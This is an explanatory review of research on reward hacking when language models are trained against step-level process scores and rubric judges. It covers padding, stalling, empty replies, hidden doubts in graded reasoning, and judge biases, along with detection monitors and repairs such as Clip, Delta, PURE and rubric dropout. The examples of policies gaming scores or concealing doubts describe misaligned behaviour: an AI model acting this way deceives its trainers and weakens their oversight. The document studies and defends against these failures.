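Scoring the reasoning does not always do this much damage. OpenAI also graded its models' reasoning by accident and concluded that the effects were probably not substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts that conclusion. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier findings on the question as inconsistent. The Google run shows that this much damage is possible, but how often it happens is unclear.

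### A reward for reflection compared with a penalty

Penalties for bad thoughts and rewards for good ones both apply to the written reasoning, so the policy can respond by changing only the wording. The easiest change is to leave out something that would be penalized or add something that would be rewarded, such as a staged correction. Training may also make such changes easier, because OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what their reasoning contains.

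R²-Write rewards a reflection only if the finished text contains the fix, a safeguard that a penalty on reasoning lacks. When the fault is real, the policy has to improve the text to earn the reward. Correcting an invented fault wastes words and makes the reasoning misleading, but it need not harm the finished text.

However, R²-Write gives a reflection a score of −1 if it fails any of the three questions. Suppose the policy writes in a reflection that it has no source for the £252,000 price of the new lights and can't find one. The doubt is sound, but there is no fix for the text to carry out, so the reflection lowers the reward. The policy would get a higher reward by keeping the figure and not mentioning the doubt. That would repeat the pattern in Google's run, and it would be harder to detect. Google could look for signs of hacking in solutions, but no program can count the unsupported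 figures in a report.

The simplest way to avoid this pressure is to reward only the finished text. Reflections improved under that reward too, from 0.586 to 0.660, and it gave the policy no direct incentive to stage corrections or hide doubts. Leaving out the step reward lowered the WritingBench score by 1.58 points.

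## How models exploit the way step scores are combined

The fourth premise is that step scores stay accurate when a model trains against them. Even if they do, the model can raise its reward by changing the number of steps, because training has to combine the scores and the model usually decides how many steps there are to score.

Adding the scores is the default, because a step's return normally includes all the later rewards. The main alternatives are the mean, the minimum and the maximum.

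### Five paragraphs or fifty

Suppose an accurate judge gives every paragraph of a report 0.9 out of 1. The policy then adds a paragraph that the judge correctly scores at 0.2.

| Rule | 5 paragraphs | 50 paragraphs | 5 plus the bad one | 50 plus the bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 45 | 4.7 | 45.2 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

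If the step scores are added up, a report ten times as long gets ten times the reward, and even a bad paragraph raises the total. Only scores below zero would discourage the policy from writing more.

A fault lowers the mean less in a long text than in a short one, though the mean does not reward length itself. The bad paragraph lowers the mean by 0.12 in the short report and by 0.01 in the long one, so the policy can offset a weak recommendation by adding safe paragraphs. The policy can also raise the mean by leaving out whatever is hard to write, until only a few easy statements remain.

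If a report's score is the minimum of its paragraph scores, the bad paragraph lowers it by 0.7 in either report, however much padding there is. But each added paragraph is another chance of a low score. If the judge wrongly marks down 5 per cent of good paragraphs, this will happen at least once in 23 per cent of reports with five good paragraphs and 92 per cent of those with fifty. The policy therefore gains by writing little and taking no risks. With the maximum, one excellent paragraph is enough however poor the rest are, and a longer report gives the policy more attempts at writing one.

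### One combined score at the end

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for combining step scores on mathematics problems. The policy was OPT-1.3B, a weak model even at the time, and the scorers had 300 million parameters and were trained on human labels from Lightman and colleagues. The policy received one reward at the end of each solution, which was the mean, product, minimum or maximum of its step scores. The product shrinks with every imperfect step, so five steps scored at 0.9 give 0.59 and fifty give 0.005. Because the reward came only at the end, the experiment tests how to combine step scores but not whether crediting each step separately helps.

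On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, taking the maximum step score raised accuracy most, by a third. The product also helped, but the mean and the minimum made the model worse. On MATH, a set of competition problems, all four rules did so, whereas a scorer that rated whole solutions improved the model by 17 or 18 per cent. Pan and colleagues suggest that their step scorer may have been too limited to judge difficult mathematics.

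Using the maximum step score worked surprisingly well, given that a solution with one sound step can still be wrong. This may be because the team clipped rewards at 0.7. Under the maximum, a solution with a single step above 0.7 gets the full reward, so most solutions may have received the same reward, in which case the scorer would have had little influence on training.

The gains are also percentages of a low starting score. The MATH test had about 500 problems, so if the model solved 25 of them, a gain of 18 per cent would mean solving four or five more. The team also used different batch sizes and learning rates for different rules. The study gives good reason to take the choice of rule seriously, but it is weak evidence for choosing any particular rule.

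### Filler steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on the sum of the step scores. They trained the PRM on hard labels, based on eight continuations of each step by a larger model. During reinforcement learning, a right final answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so six empty steps scoring 0.9 each earned more than a right answer.

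When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contained no calculations. Later steps were just one word or an emoji. The return for this solution was 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps.

The PRM scored "Solve" too high, or at least it was measuring the wrong thing, since an empty step contains no error. But it gave reasonably low scores to the emoji (0.20) and the step "nothing" (0.13), and adding those steps still increased the summed reward.

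Two obvious fixes are to subtract a fixed penalty for each step and to divide the total by the number of steps. Gao and colleagues tested both on solutions they had padded by hand, and under either one the padded version could still score higher than the original. With a penalty of 0.3, a filler step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.6 to the total. Dividing by the number of steps gives the mean, which rises if the policy keeps repeating a high-scoring last sentence.

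### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two other repairs. If s_k is the PRM's score for step k of a solution with K steps, Clip changes the reward to

reward for step k = min(s_k − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. Steps that score above it earn nothing and weaker ones lose points. Delta pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

reward for step k = s_k − s_(k+1)

except that the second-to-last step earns its full score and the last step earns nothing, because the reward for the final answer already covers it. Here are both rules applied to a four-step solution, leaving out the reward for the answer:

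| Step | Score | Clip, with η = 0.75 | Delta | Return with Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

With Clip, the total cannot exceed zero, so a model gains nothing by adding filler. With Delta, the intermediate scores cancel, much as in potential-based shaping, and the total is always the score of the first step. Each step's return is its own score plus the reward for the final answer. SH-PRM also trains each step on its own score, but without the reward for the final answer.

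These are the accuracies on MATH. The first column takes the model's most probable answer and the second samples at random.

| Reward | Most probable | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
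| Plus step scores with both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The repairs prevent the damage, but the remaining benefit is small. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, adding step scores with both repairs changed accuracy on the most probable answer by between −0.4 and +0.9 points and raised accuracy on sampled answers by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

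### Why the sum favours planning over solving

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) explains the problems with summing step scores in more detail and proposes PURE, a method that uses the minimum instead. Its PRM had the best average score at the time among the models the paper compared on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. The PRM gives faulty steps negative scores, so adding filler is not the only way to raise the total.

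One of their examples is an attempt at a geometry problem with three planning steps followed by six solving steps. The returns exclude the baseline and the KL penalty.

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
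| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the step scores are summed, training reinforces every planning step and discourages every solving step, including the two that scored well. Planning is safe because a statement of intent is rarely wrong, while calculations sometimes are. If the policy had stopped after step 3, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54. Over many problems, it learns to explain how to find the answer and then stop.

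PURE makes every step slightly less probable, as a reward for right answers would, since this attempt failed. It multiplies each score r_i by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

weight of step i = e^(−r_i/T) / Σ e^(−r_j/T)

The table uses T = 1, but training used T = 0.1, which brings the rule close to a true minimum. For scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted scores are then 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. Each step's return is the sum of the weighted scores from that step onwards, so the first two steps get returns of about 0.2 and the third gets nearly zero. In general, every step up to and including the worst one gets a return close to the worst step's score, and later steps get almost nothing.

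### How PURE did, and when it failed

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 problems and averaged its accuracy over five tests. Before training it was 39.5 per cent.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Known answers to all problems | 48.3% |
| PRM only, with the minimum | 49.3% |
| PRM with the minimum, plus known answers to 800 problems | 53.3% |

Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25, and accuracy had dropped to about 30 per cent by step 80. Adding the 800 known answers did not prevent this. Training on the minimum step score reached the same accuracy as training on known answers alone in about 30 per cent as many training steps. This result is some of the best evidence that step scores can train a model without known answers.

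It worked only until about training step 270, when the share of right answers fell sharply while the PRM's scores kept rising. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text so far, so the score can't reflect that nothing will follow. A polite phrase contains no error, so a reply with that single step has a high minimum score. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

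The 49.3 per cent comes from the best version saved during training, chosen by testing the saved models on problems with known answers. Someone teaching a model to write reports would need another trusted measure to know when to stop training.

The policy also learned to write whole solutions as a single step when the team used a different baseline. The team subtracted the group's average reward per step from every step's reward, so solutions with more steps lost more. For example, if the average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a combined score of 0.8, a solution with one step ends up with 0.7 and a solution with ten steps ends up with −0.2. A blank line marked the end of a step, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines. Measuring the baseline over tokens removed this incentive.

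### A few known answers

Cheng and colleagues added known answers to a tenth of the problems, which kept training stable and gave the best average score on all three models they tried. The size of the gain is less certain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 49.3 to 53.3 per cent, but most of that rise came from one test, where the score went from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four tests rose only from 45.4 to 46.0. The other two models gained 2 and 3 points.

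Checking solutions against known answers did not prevent every failure either. Training collapsed at step 365 in a run on Qwen2.5-7B that also used known answers but doubled the PRM's rewards. Some long, highly repetitive solutions ended in the right answer, so the answer check rewarded them, and within five updates the policy had learned to repeat itself. The team then tried using a program to detect repetition and marking those solutions wrong, but the policy began repeating itself in slightly different words, which the program missed.

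### More steps, or just one

*SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), later renamed ScalePRM, used no known answers. A 32-billion-parameter model produced the PRM's training data by checking each solution 16 times, with a majority vote deciding whether each step was right. The resulting PRM comments on every step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, marked its steps with tags.

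The team tried several ways of turning these judgements into rewards. One gave 60 per cent of the weight to the verdict and 40 per cent to the share of correct steps:

reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × correct steps / all steps

The policy responded by splitting simple operations into many steps. Early in training it solved one problem in 19 steps, and later it took 39 to reach the same answer. If one step is wrong, the reward is 0.979 with 19 steps and 0.990 with 39. This gap is tiny, but when every solution in a group passes the verdict, it is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales it up to a full-sized advantage.

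Another version gave each correct step a reward of 1/K in a solution with K steps, then normalised the rewards across all the steps in a group of solutions. The policy learned to put its whole solution inside one pair of tags, so that it counted as a single step. If 15 solutions have ten correct steps each, worth 0.1 per step, and a sixteenth has one correct step worth 1, normalisation gives the single step about +12 and each of the others about −0.08, though all of them are correct.

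A third version, Selective Advantage, bases the update on the verdict on the solution but skips any step whose label conflicts with that verdict, such as a correct step in a failed solution. Without a penalty on the number of steps, it too led to longer solutions. The PRM detected fewer of the errors in these solutions, so it had less effect on which steps the update reinforced.

In SPARK's better-known result, the policy averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9 for the same model trained on known answers. But the reward in that run was only the verdict, so every token in a solution got the same advantage. The result shows that a scorer that examines each step can be good enough to replace an answer key in mathematics, but not that rewarding each step helps. The best evidence that it does is Selective Advantage, which averaged 44.0 per cent on three of the tests,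 compared with 41.1 for the verdict alone. Two of those tests have only 30 problems each, so one extra right answer on either raises the average by more than a point.

The comments made more difference than the step labels. On the same three tests, a scorer that gave only a verdict led to an average of 33.5 per cent, and one that labelled each step without comment led to 34.0. This suggests having the judge write a critique of every section before it scores the whole report. Because this method produces no step rewards, it would not reward the policy for changing the number of sections.

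Even the verdict could be exploited without strict formatting rules. The policy answered the assigned problem incorrectly, then added an easy one that it could solve, and the PRM gave the response full marks. In one case, the policy gave a wrong answer to a question about how long a woman's walk takes, then multiplied a matrix by −½.

### The same tricks in a report

All of these experiments are on mathematics, but the rules combine step scores in the same way for any subject. The table describes what the same incentives could produce in a report on street lights.

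| In mathematics | In a report | What rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Filler steps | Sections that nobody needs, such as a history of street lighting | Sum |
| Planning without solving | Pages on how the council might compare the options, but no comparison | Sum, when errors lose points |
| One operation split into many steps | Strings of one-sentence paragraphs, each obviously true | Mean |
| A whole solution in one step | One giant paragraph with costs, options and recommendation | Dividing each reward by the number of steps |
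| "Thank you." | "The council should weigh its options carefully." | Minimum |
| An extra problem, solved correctly | A flawless section on something else | A scorer that doesn't check relevance |

Some of these exploits have already appeared in models trained to write prose. Fine-Grained RLHF, which adds up sentence rewards, produced much longer answers without its relevance scorer. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, answers became shorter when the reward was the share of supported sentences and there was no KL penalty. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a policy that learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers.

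The more absurd outcomes are less likely, because a capable judge given the council's request for 3,000 words would reject "Thank you." as a report and score an emoji close to zero. Padding is harder to deal with in prose than in mathematics, because a longer report is sometimes better. The judge has to determine whether a report needs a fifth example, which a proof would not need.

### Repairs without an answer key

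Several of the fixes rely on an answer key. *PAPO* (2026) describes a policy trained on a judge's rubric score for its reasoning. Accuracy rose to 44.0 per cent by training step 300, and then solutions grew longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 per cent within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum. *PAPO*'s remedy is to compare rubric scores only among solutions with the right answer. ReNorm likewise keeps steps in failed attempts from earning a positive reward. For a report, the nearest equivalent is R²-Write's condition that the finished text must at least tie with a reference, but this check is only as good as the judge that compares the two.

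Mixing in a few prompts with known answers is unlikely to work as well for long texts as it did for PURE. Cheng and colleagues chose the 800 problems at random from the same set as the other 7,200, so the policy had no way to distinguish the problems whose answers a program would check. It could easily distinguish a mathematics problem from a request for a report, and could solve the mathematics correctly while padding the reports. The checked prompts would have to be requests for reports too, perhaps a random tenth for which people grade the results, but nobody in these studies tried that.

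Clip and Delta don't require an answer key, but Gao and colleagues always used them with one. On its own, Clip gives the highest possible reward, zero, to any text without a weak step, so an empty text would receive it. Delta gives the last step no reward of its own, so a recommendation at the end of a report would be rewarded only through the score for the whole text. Both rules therefore need a judge to score the whole text in place of the answer check. Taking the minimum step score has the same weakness as Clip, as PURE's collapse late in training showed.

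Trainers can also reward detail directly, but this can reduce accuracy. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* reports two attempts to stop its policy from writing too little. A bonus for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's hardly raised the number of claims, probably because the original answers were long but full of errors and the judge preferred the policy's short ones. A bonus based on the number of claims relative to the original answer led to the lowest accuracy on three factuality tests.

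The formula from Chen and colleagues is a compromise between a mean and a sum. If every claim is true, its first term is only 0.5 for an answer with one claim and 0.98 for an answer with fifty. In the second term, the eleventh true claim adds 0.087 before weighting and the fifty-first adds 0.019, so padding an already detailed answer raises the score very little.

In a separate experiment that trained on pairs of answers, Chen and colleagues discarded any pair whose lengths differed by more than 10 per cent. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so the model would otherwise have learned to be brief. Trainers who score whole reports could similarly compare only reports of about the same length. This needs no answer key, though it leaves some samples unused.

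### Fixing the outline

The simplest way to stop a policy from exploiting the number of steps is to fix that number. If every report in a group has six sections, the sum of the section scores is always six times their mean, so ranking by either gives the same order. Both also produce the same advantages in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. A program can check that each heading appears once and that the text under it has a minimum length, which rules out steps like "Thank you." and most giant paragraphs.

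SH-PRM goes further and never combines scores across sections. Xu and colleagues compare only versions of the same section, so the policy cannot gain by adding a section, splitting one in two or hiding a bad one among good ones. This is an advantage over the methods that failed in mathematics, and it does not require an answer key.

It also means the policy never learns how many sections a report needs. In the SH-PRM training data, a program picked the number of sections at random, from three to six, before a language model wrote the outline. A question that two sections could answer still got at least three, and the policy earned its reward by filling them all. If trainers let the policy write the outline and reward it with the sum of the section scores, it again has an incentive to add sections.

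A fixed outline also doesn't prevent padding within a section. SH-PRM's sections are long, and none of its three criteria penalises wordiness, so a policy could fill a section with harmless, on-topic sentences. Whether this would increase its reward depends on the judge. A target length range, like the one in LongWriter-Zero, would limit the padding but not remove it.

Dr.Credit gives a page no credit for repeating earlier evidence, and a similar rule could allow the number of paragraphs to vary. The judge would have a list of points that the report must cover, and a paragraph would earn credit only for listed points that no earlier paragraph had made. The total reward could not exceed the combined value of the listed points, however many paragraphs the policy wrote. But the policy would earn nothing for a good point missing from the list.

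## When the scorer itself is over-optimised

A fixed outline stops a policy from raising its reward by adding sections, but the policy can still learn which sentences the judge overrates. The fourth premise fails if the policy exploits these errors instead of writing better.

Researchers look for over-optimisation by comparing two scores. The proxy score is the one the model is trained to raise. The gold score comes from a more trusted source, such as a stronger judge or human readers, and is not used in training. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, training has gone on too long.

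### The curve from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two scores drift apart. They used one reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then trained policies against the proxies. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold reward = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data, and the starting model's gold reward is zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

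| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

At a distance of 7.4, the policy is no better than the model it started from, and beyond that it is worse. In general, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), so a policy loses everything it gained by the time it has moved about 2.7 times as far as the peak. A more accurate scorer moves both points outwards. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

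In these experiments, a KL penalty gave the policy a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve its gold score, so the peak was no higher. The penalty can stop a policy from moving too far, much as ending training early would, but it doesn't correct the scorer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape when it fitted the formula to methods that train directly on pairs of answers, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A trainer therefore cannot use the curve to work out how many labels would make a scorer safe for a given amount of training.

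### Step scorers under pressure

The 2022 curve describes scores for whole answers. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026) tested process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a mathematical solution. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with a PRM's scores as the only reward. The correct answers served as the gold standard.

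With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

To find out how much of the reward came from style, the team had GPT-4o reword the trained policy's solutions to the following year's problems without changing the mathematics. If the PRM rewarded only the reasoning, the scores should have stayed the same.

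| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent. Hardly any of the policy's answers in training were right, so the remaining 57 per cent came from the PRM overrating something other than the wording, not from a real improvement. The 43 per cent is approximate because the published comparison does not include reworded solutions from the untrained policy. In a separate test on a larger Skywork PRM, rewording ordinary solutions usually changed the score by less than 0.1, so rewording alone probably doesn't account for the whole 0.169 drop.

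With a second PRM, from Qwen, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy now produced only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The team had used the lowest step score as the reward, which left the same loophole as in PURE.

A scorer that resists strings designed to raise its scores can still fail in training. Before training, the Qwen PRM had looked more robust than the small Skywork PRM. The team had searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. On solutions not used in the search, one such string raised the Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92, mostly with connecting words such as "Therefore". The strings found for the Qwen PRM slightly lowered its scores. Yet the policy learned to exploit the Qwen PRM faster, by leaving out the solution instead of disguising its faults.

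These results probably exaggerate the danger for long texts. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so the PRM had few good solutions to reinforce, and exploiting its errors was the easiest way to a higher score. In PURE, a larger policy trained on the minimum step score alone improved at mathematics before it collapsed. A policy that already writes passable reports would give the PRM more good work to reinforce. The more worrying finding for reports is that the PRMs detected local features such as fluency but not whether the solution was making progress. A judge that reads one section at a time could likewise fail to detect whether an argument is progressing.

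### Plausible reasoning in other subjects

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, examined about 84,000 model-written solutions to 5,750 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that also covers subjects such as law and psychology. A solution's score was the sum of the labels on its lines of reasoning (+1 for good, −1 for poor), plus one point if the final answer was right. A wrong solution with eight good lines therefore scored higher (8) than a right one with four (5).

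For each question, the team found the solution with the highest total. About 30 per cent of these top-scoring solutions were wrong. Of all the right solutions, 86 per cent scored below the top, though in many cases the top solution may have been a longer one that was also right. Training a policy on these totals would have rewarded long, plausible reasoning whether or not it led to the right answer. The team did not train one, so the study shows the incentive but not how a model responds to it.

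One of their remedies subtracts a solution's average step score from each of its steps. For example, scores of +1, +1, −1 and +1 have an average of 0.5, so they become +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5, which add up to zero. The total reward is then just the reward for the final answer, so adding lines doesn't increase it. This eliminated wrong top-scoring solutions from the data. But like Clip and Delta, it relies on checking the final answer, and reports have no such check.

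### Training against a rubric judge

Three studies from 2026 measured what happens when models train on rubric scores for open-ended answers. All three score whole answers, not passages.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a judge model decided whether the answer met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to produce the gold score.

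On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of criteria and wrongly gave credit on 10 per cent. Despite this agreement, the proxy score rose steeply during training while the gold score levelled off.

The team examined the criteria that an answer had newly met since the last check, 25 training steps earlier, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

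| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the apparent progress was false. Some false credit is due to chance, because a judge that scores a criterion inconsistently will sometimes record it as newly met, but chance does not explain why the false share kept rising. A judge's accuracy on text from before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training. The same pattern appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

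The team sorted 53,447 cases of false credit into three kinds. The examples here are invented for the street-light report.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts part of a criterion | 36.0% | The rubric asks for the payback period and the interest rate behind it, and the report gives only the period |
| It fills in something unstated | 34.6% | The rubric asks why one supplier is best, and the report names the supplier without a reason |
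| It accepts a loosely related point | 29.4% | The rubric asks how dimming affects accidents, and the report discusses road safety in general |

GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often. So a better judge helps a great deal, but it costs more to run.

Trainers who cannot afford a panel can look for signs of over-optimisation in the policy itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. GPT-4o-mini's own score did not reveal this peak, because it was still rising at or near the end. Trainers can use the gap to detect when a policy has stopped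 getting better at the rubric, but not to judge whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is not

The strong judge did not solve everything. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics. When the same three models compared the answers without rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the changes in their ratings without rubrics were:

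| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics explain much of this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9 per cent to faults it should avoid. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way it can mislead or ramble. During training, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

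Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. No human readers compared the two sets of answers, and the panel may dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would. Still, the finding makes it less reassuring that the strong-judge policy's HealthBench score rose until the end of training. HealthBench is a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, but it also puts 76 per cent of its weight on things to include, so a policy can do well on it for the same reason that it does well on the training rubrics. Over-optimisation can therefore go undetected when the gold score uses the same style of rubric as the proxy.

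### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

In an ordinary run, it is hard to say which of a judge's preferences the policy has exploited, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to the reward:

proxy score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

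The feature was a set of words, a certain layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The ordinary judge's score served as the gold score. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of the four biases, once on general instructions and once on medical questions, for a total of eight runs.

The model exploited the bias in six of them. It found some biases much sooner than others, and the team linked this to how often the feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. They measured the link with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones.

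| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| General instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| General instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. This is probably because features that accompany good answers become more common as a policy learns to write better answers, so the policy soon receives the bonus for them. There were only six runs, and the planted bonuses were more consistent than a real judge's preferences. If the pattern holds for reports, the first biases to worry about are those that favour marks of competent writing, such as tidy headings, summaries and confident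 conclusions.

Hacking also damaged the model's abilities. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs to find when hacking starts, though it does not repair the reward. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and proxy scores, but not the ordinary judge's score. By comparing early answers with late ones, it placed the start within 16 steps of the reference point in five of the six runs, and was 82 steps off in the other. Simpler monitors, which examined training step by step without such comparisons, missed the hacking in three runs.

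### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reward harder to exploit in the first place. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, using proxy scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, supplied a gold score on questions from other test sets.

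When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on full medical rubrics, both scores rose until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2 per cent, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, the gold score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but contained little information. On the scientific questions, all of these late answers reached the length limit.

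A judge that always scores 30 points too high would produce a constant gap, not one that widens as the gold score falls. The result could still be misleading if the gold judge's errors changed with the policy, but the empty templates suggest that the decline was real.

The remedy is to leave out a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the answers in a GRPO group face the same selection, so their scores remain comparable. A template that satisfies "is well organised" then earns nothing for it in the steps that omit this criterion. These are the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

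| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. It hardly changed the peak on the medical questions but raised it by about two points on the scientific ones. A trainer who used the full rubric but stopped at the peak would have done better than one who used dropout and trained for 600 steps. Dropout is most useful to trainers who have no gold score for deciding when to stop. Leaving out about 60 per cent of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than using them all, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

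Rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. If two criteria both reward clear structure and each has a separate 50 per cent chance of being left out, both disappear only a quarter of the time. The team's second version groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so both disappear half the time. In the published comparisons, this raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

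The largest of those gains is doubtful. It comes from the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the only setting where the team ran each version twice. The published gain of 2.8 points is from the later pair of runs, which scored 25.9 with grouped dropout and 23.1 with ordinary dropout. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout did better, scoring 26.2 against 25.1. The two runs of ordinary dropout differed by 3.1 points, more than the total gain from dropout on medical questions at 8 billion parameters. The 7-point gain on scientific questions is harder to attribute to chance, and most of the smaller models' results are in the same direction.

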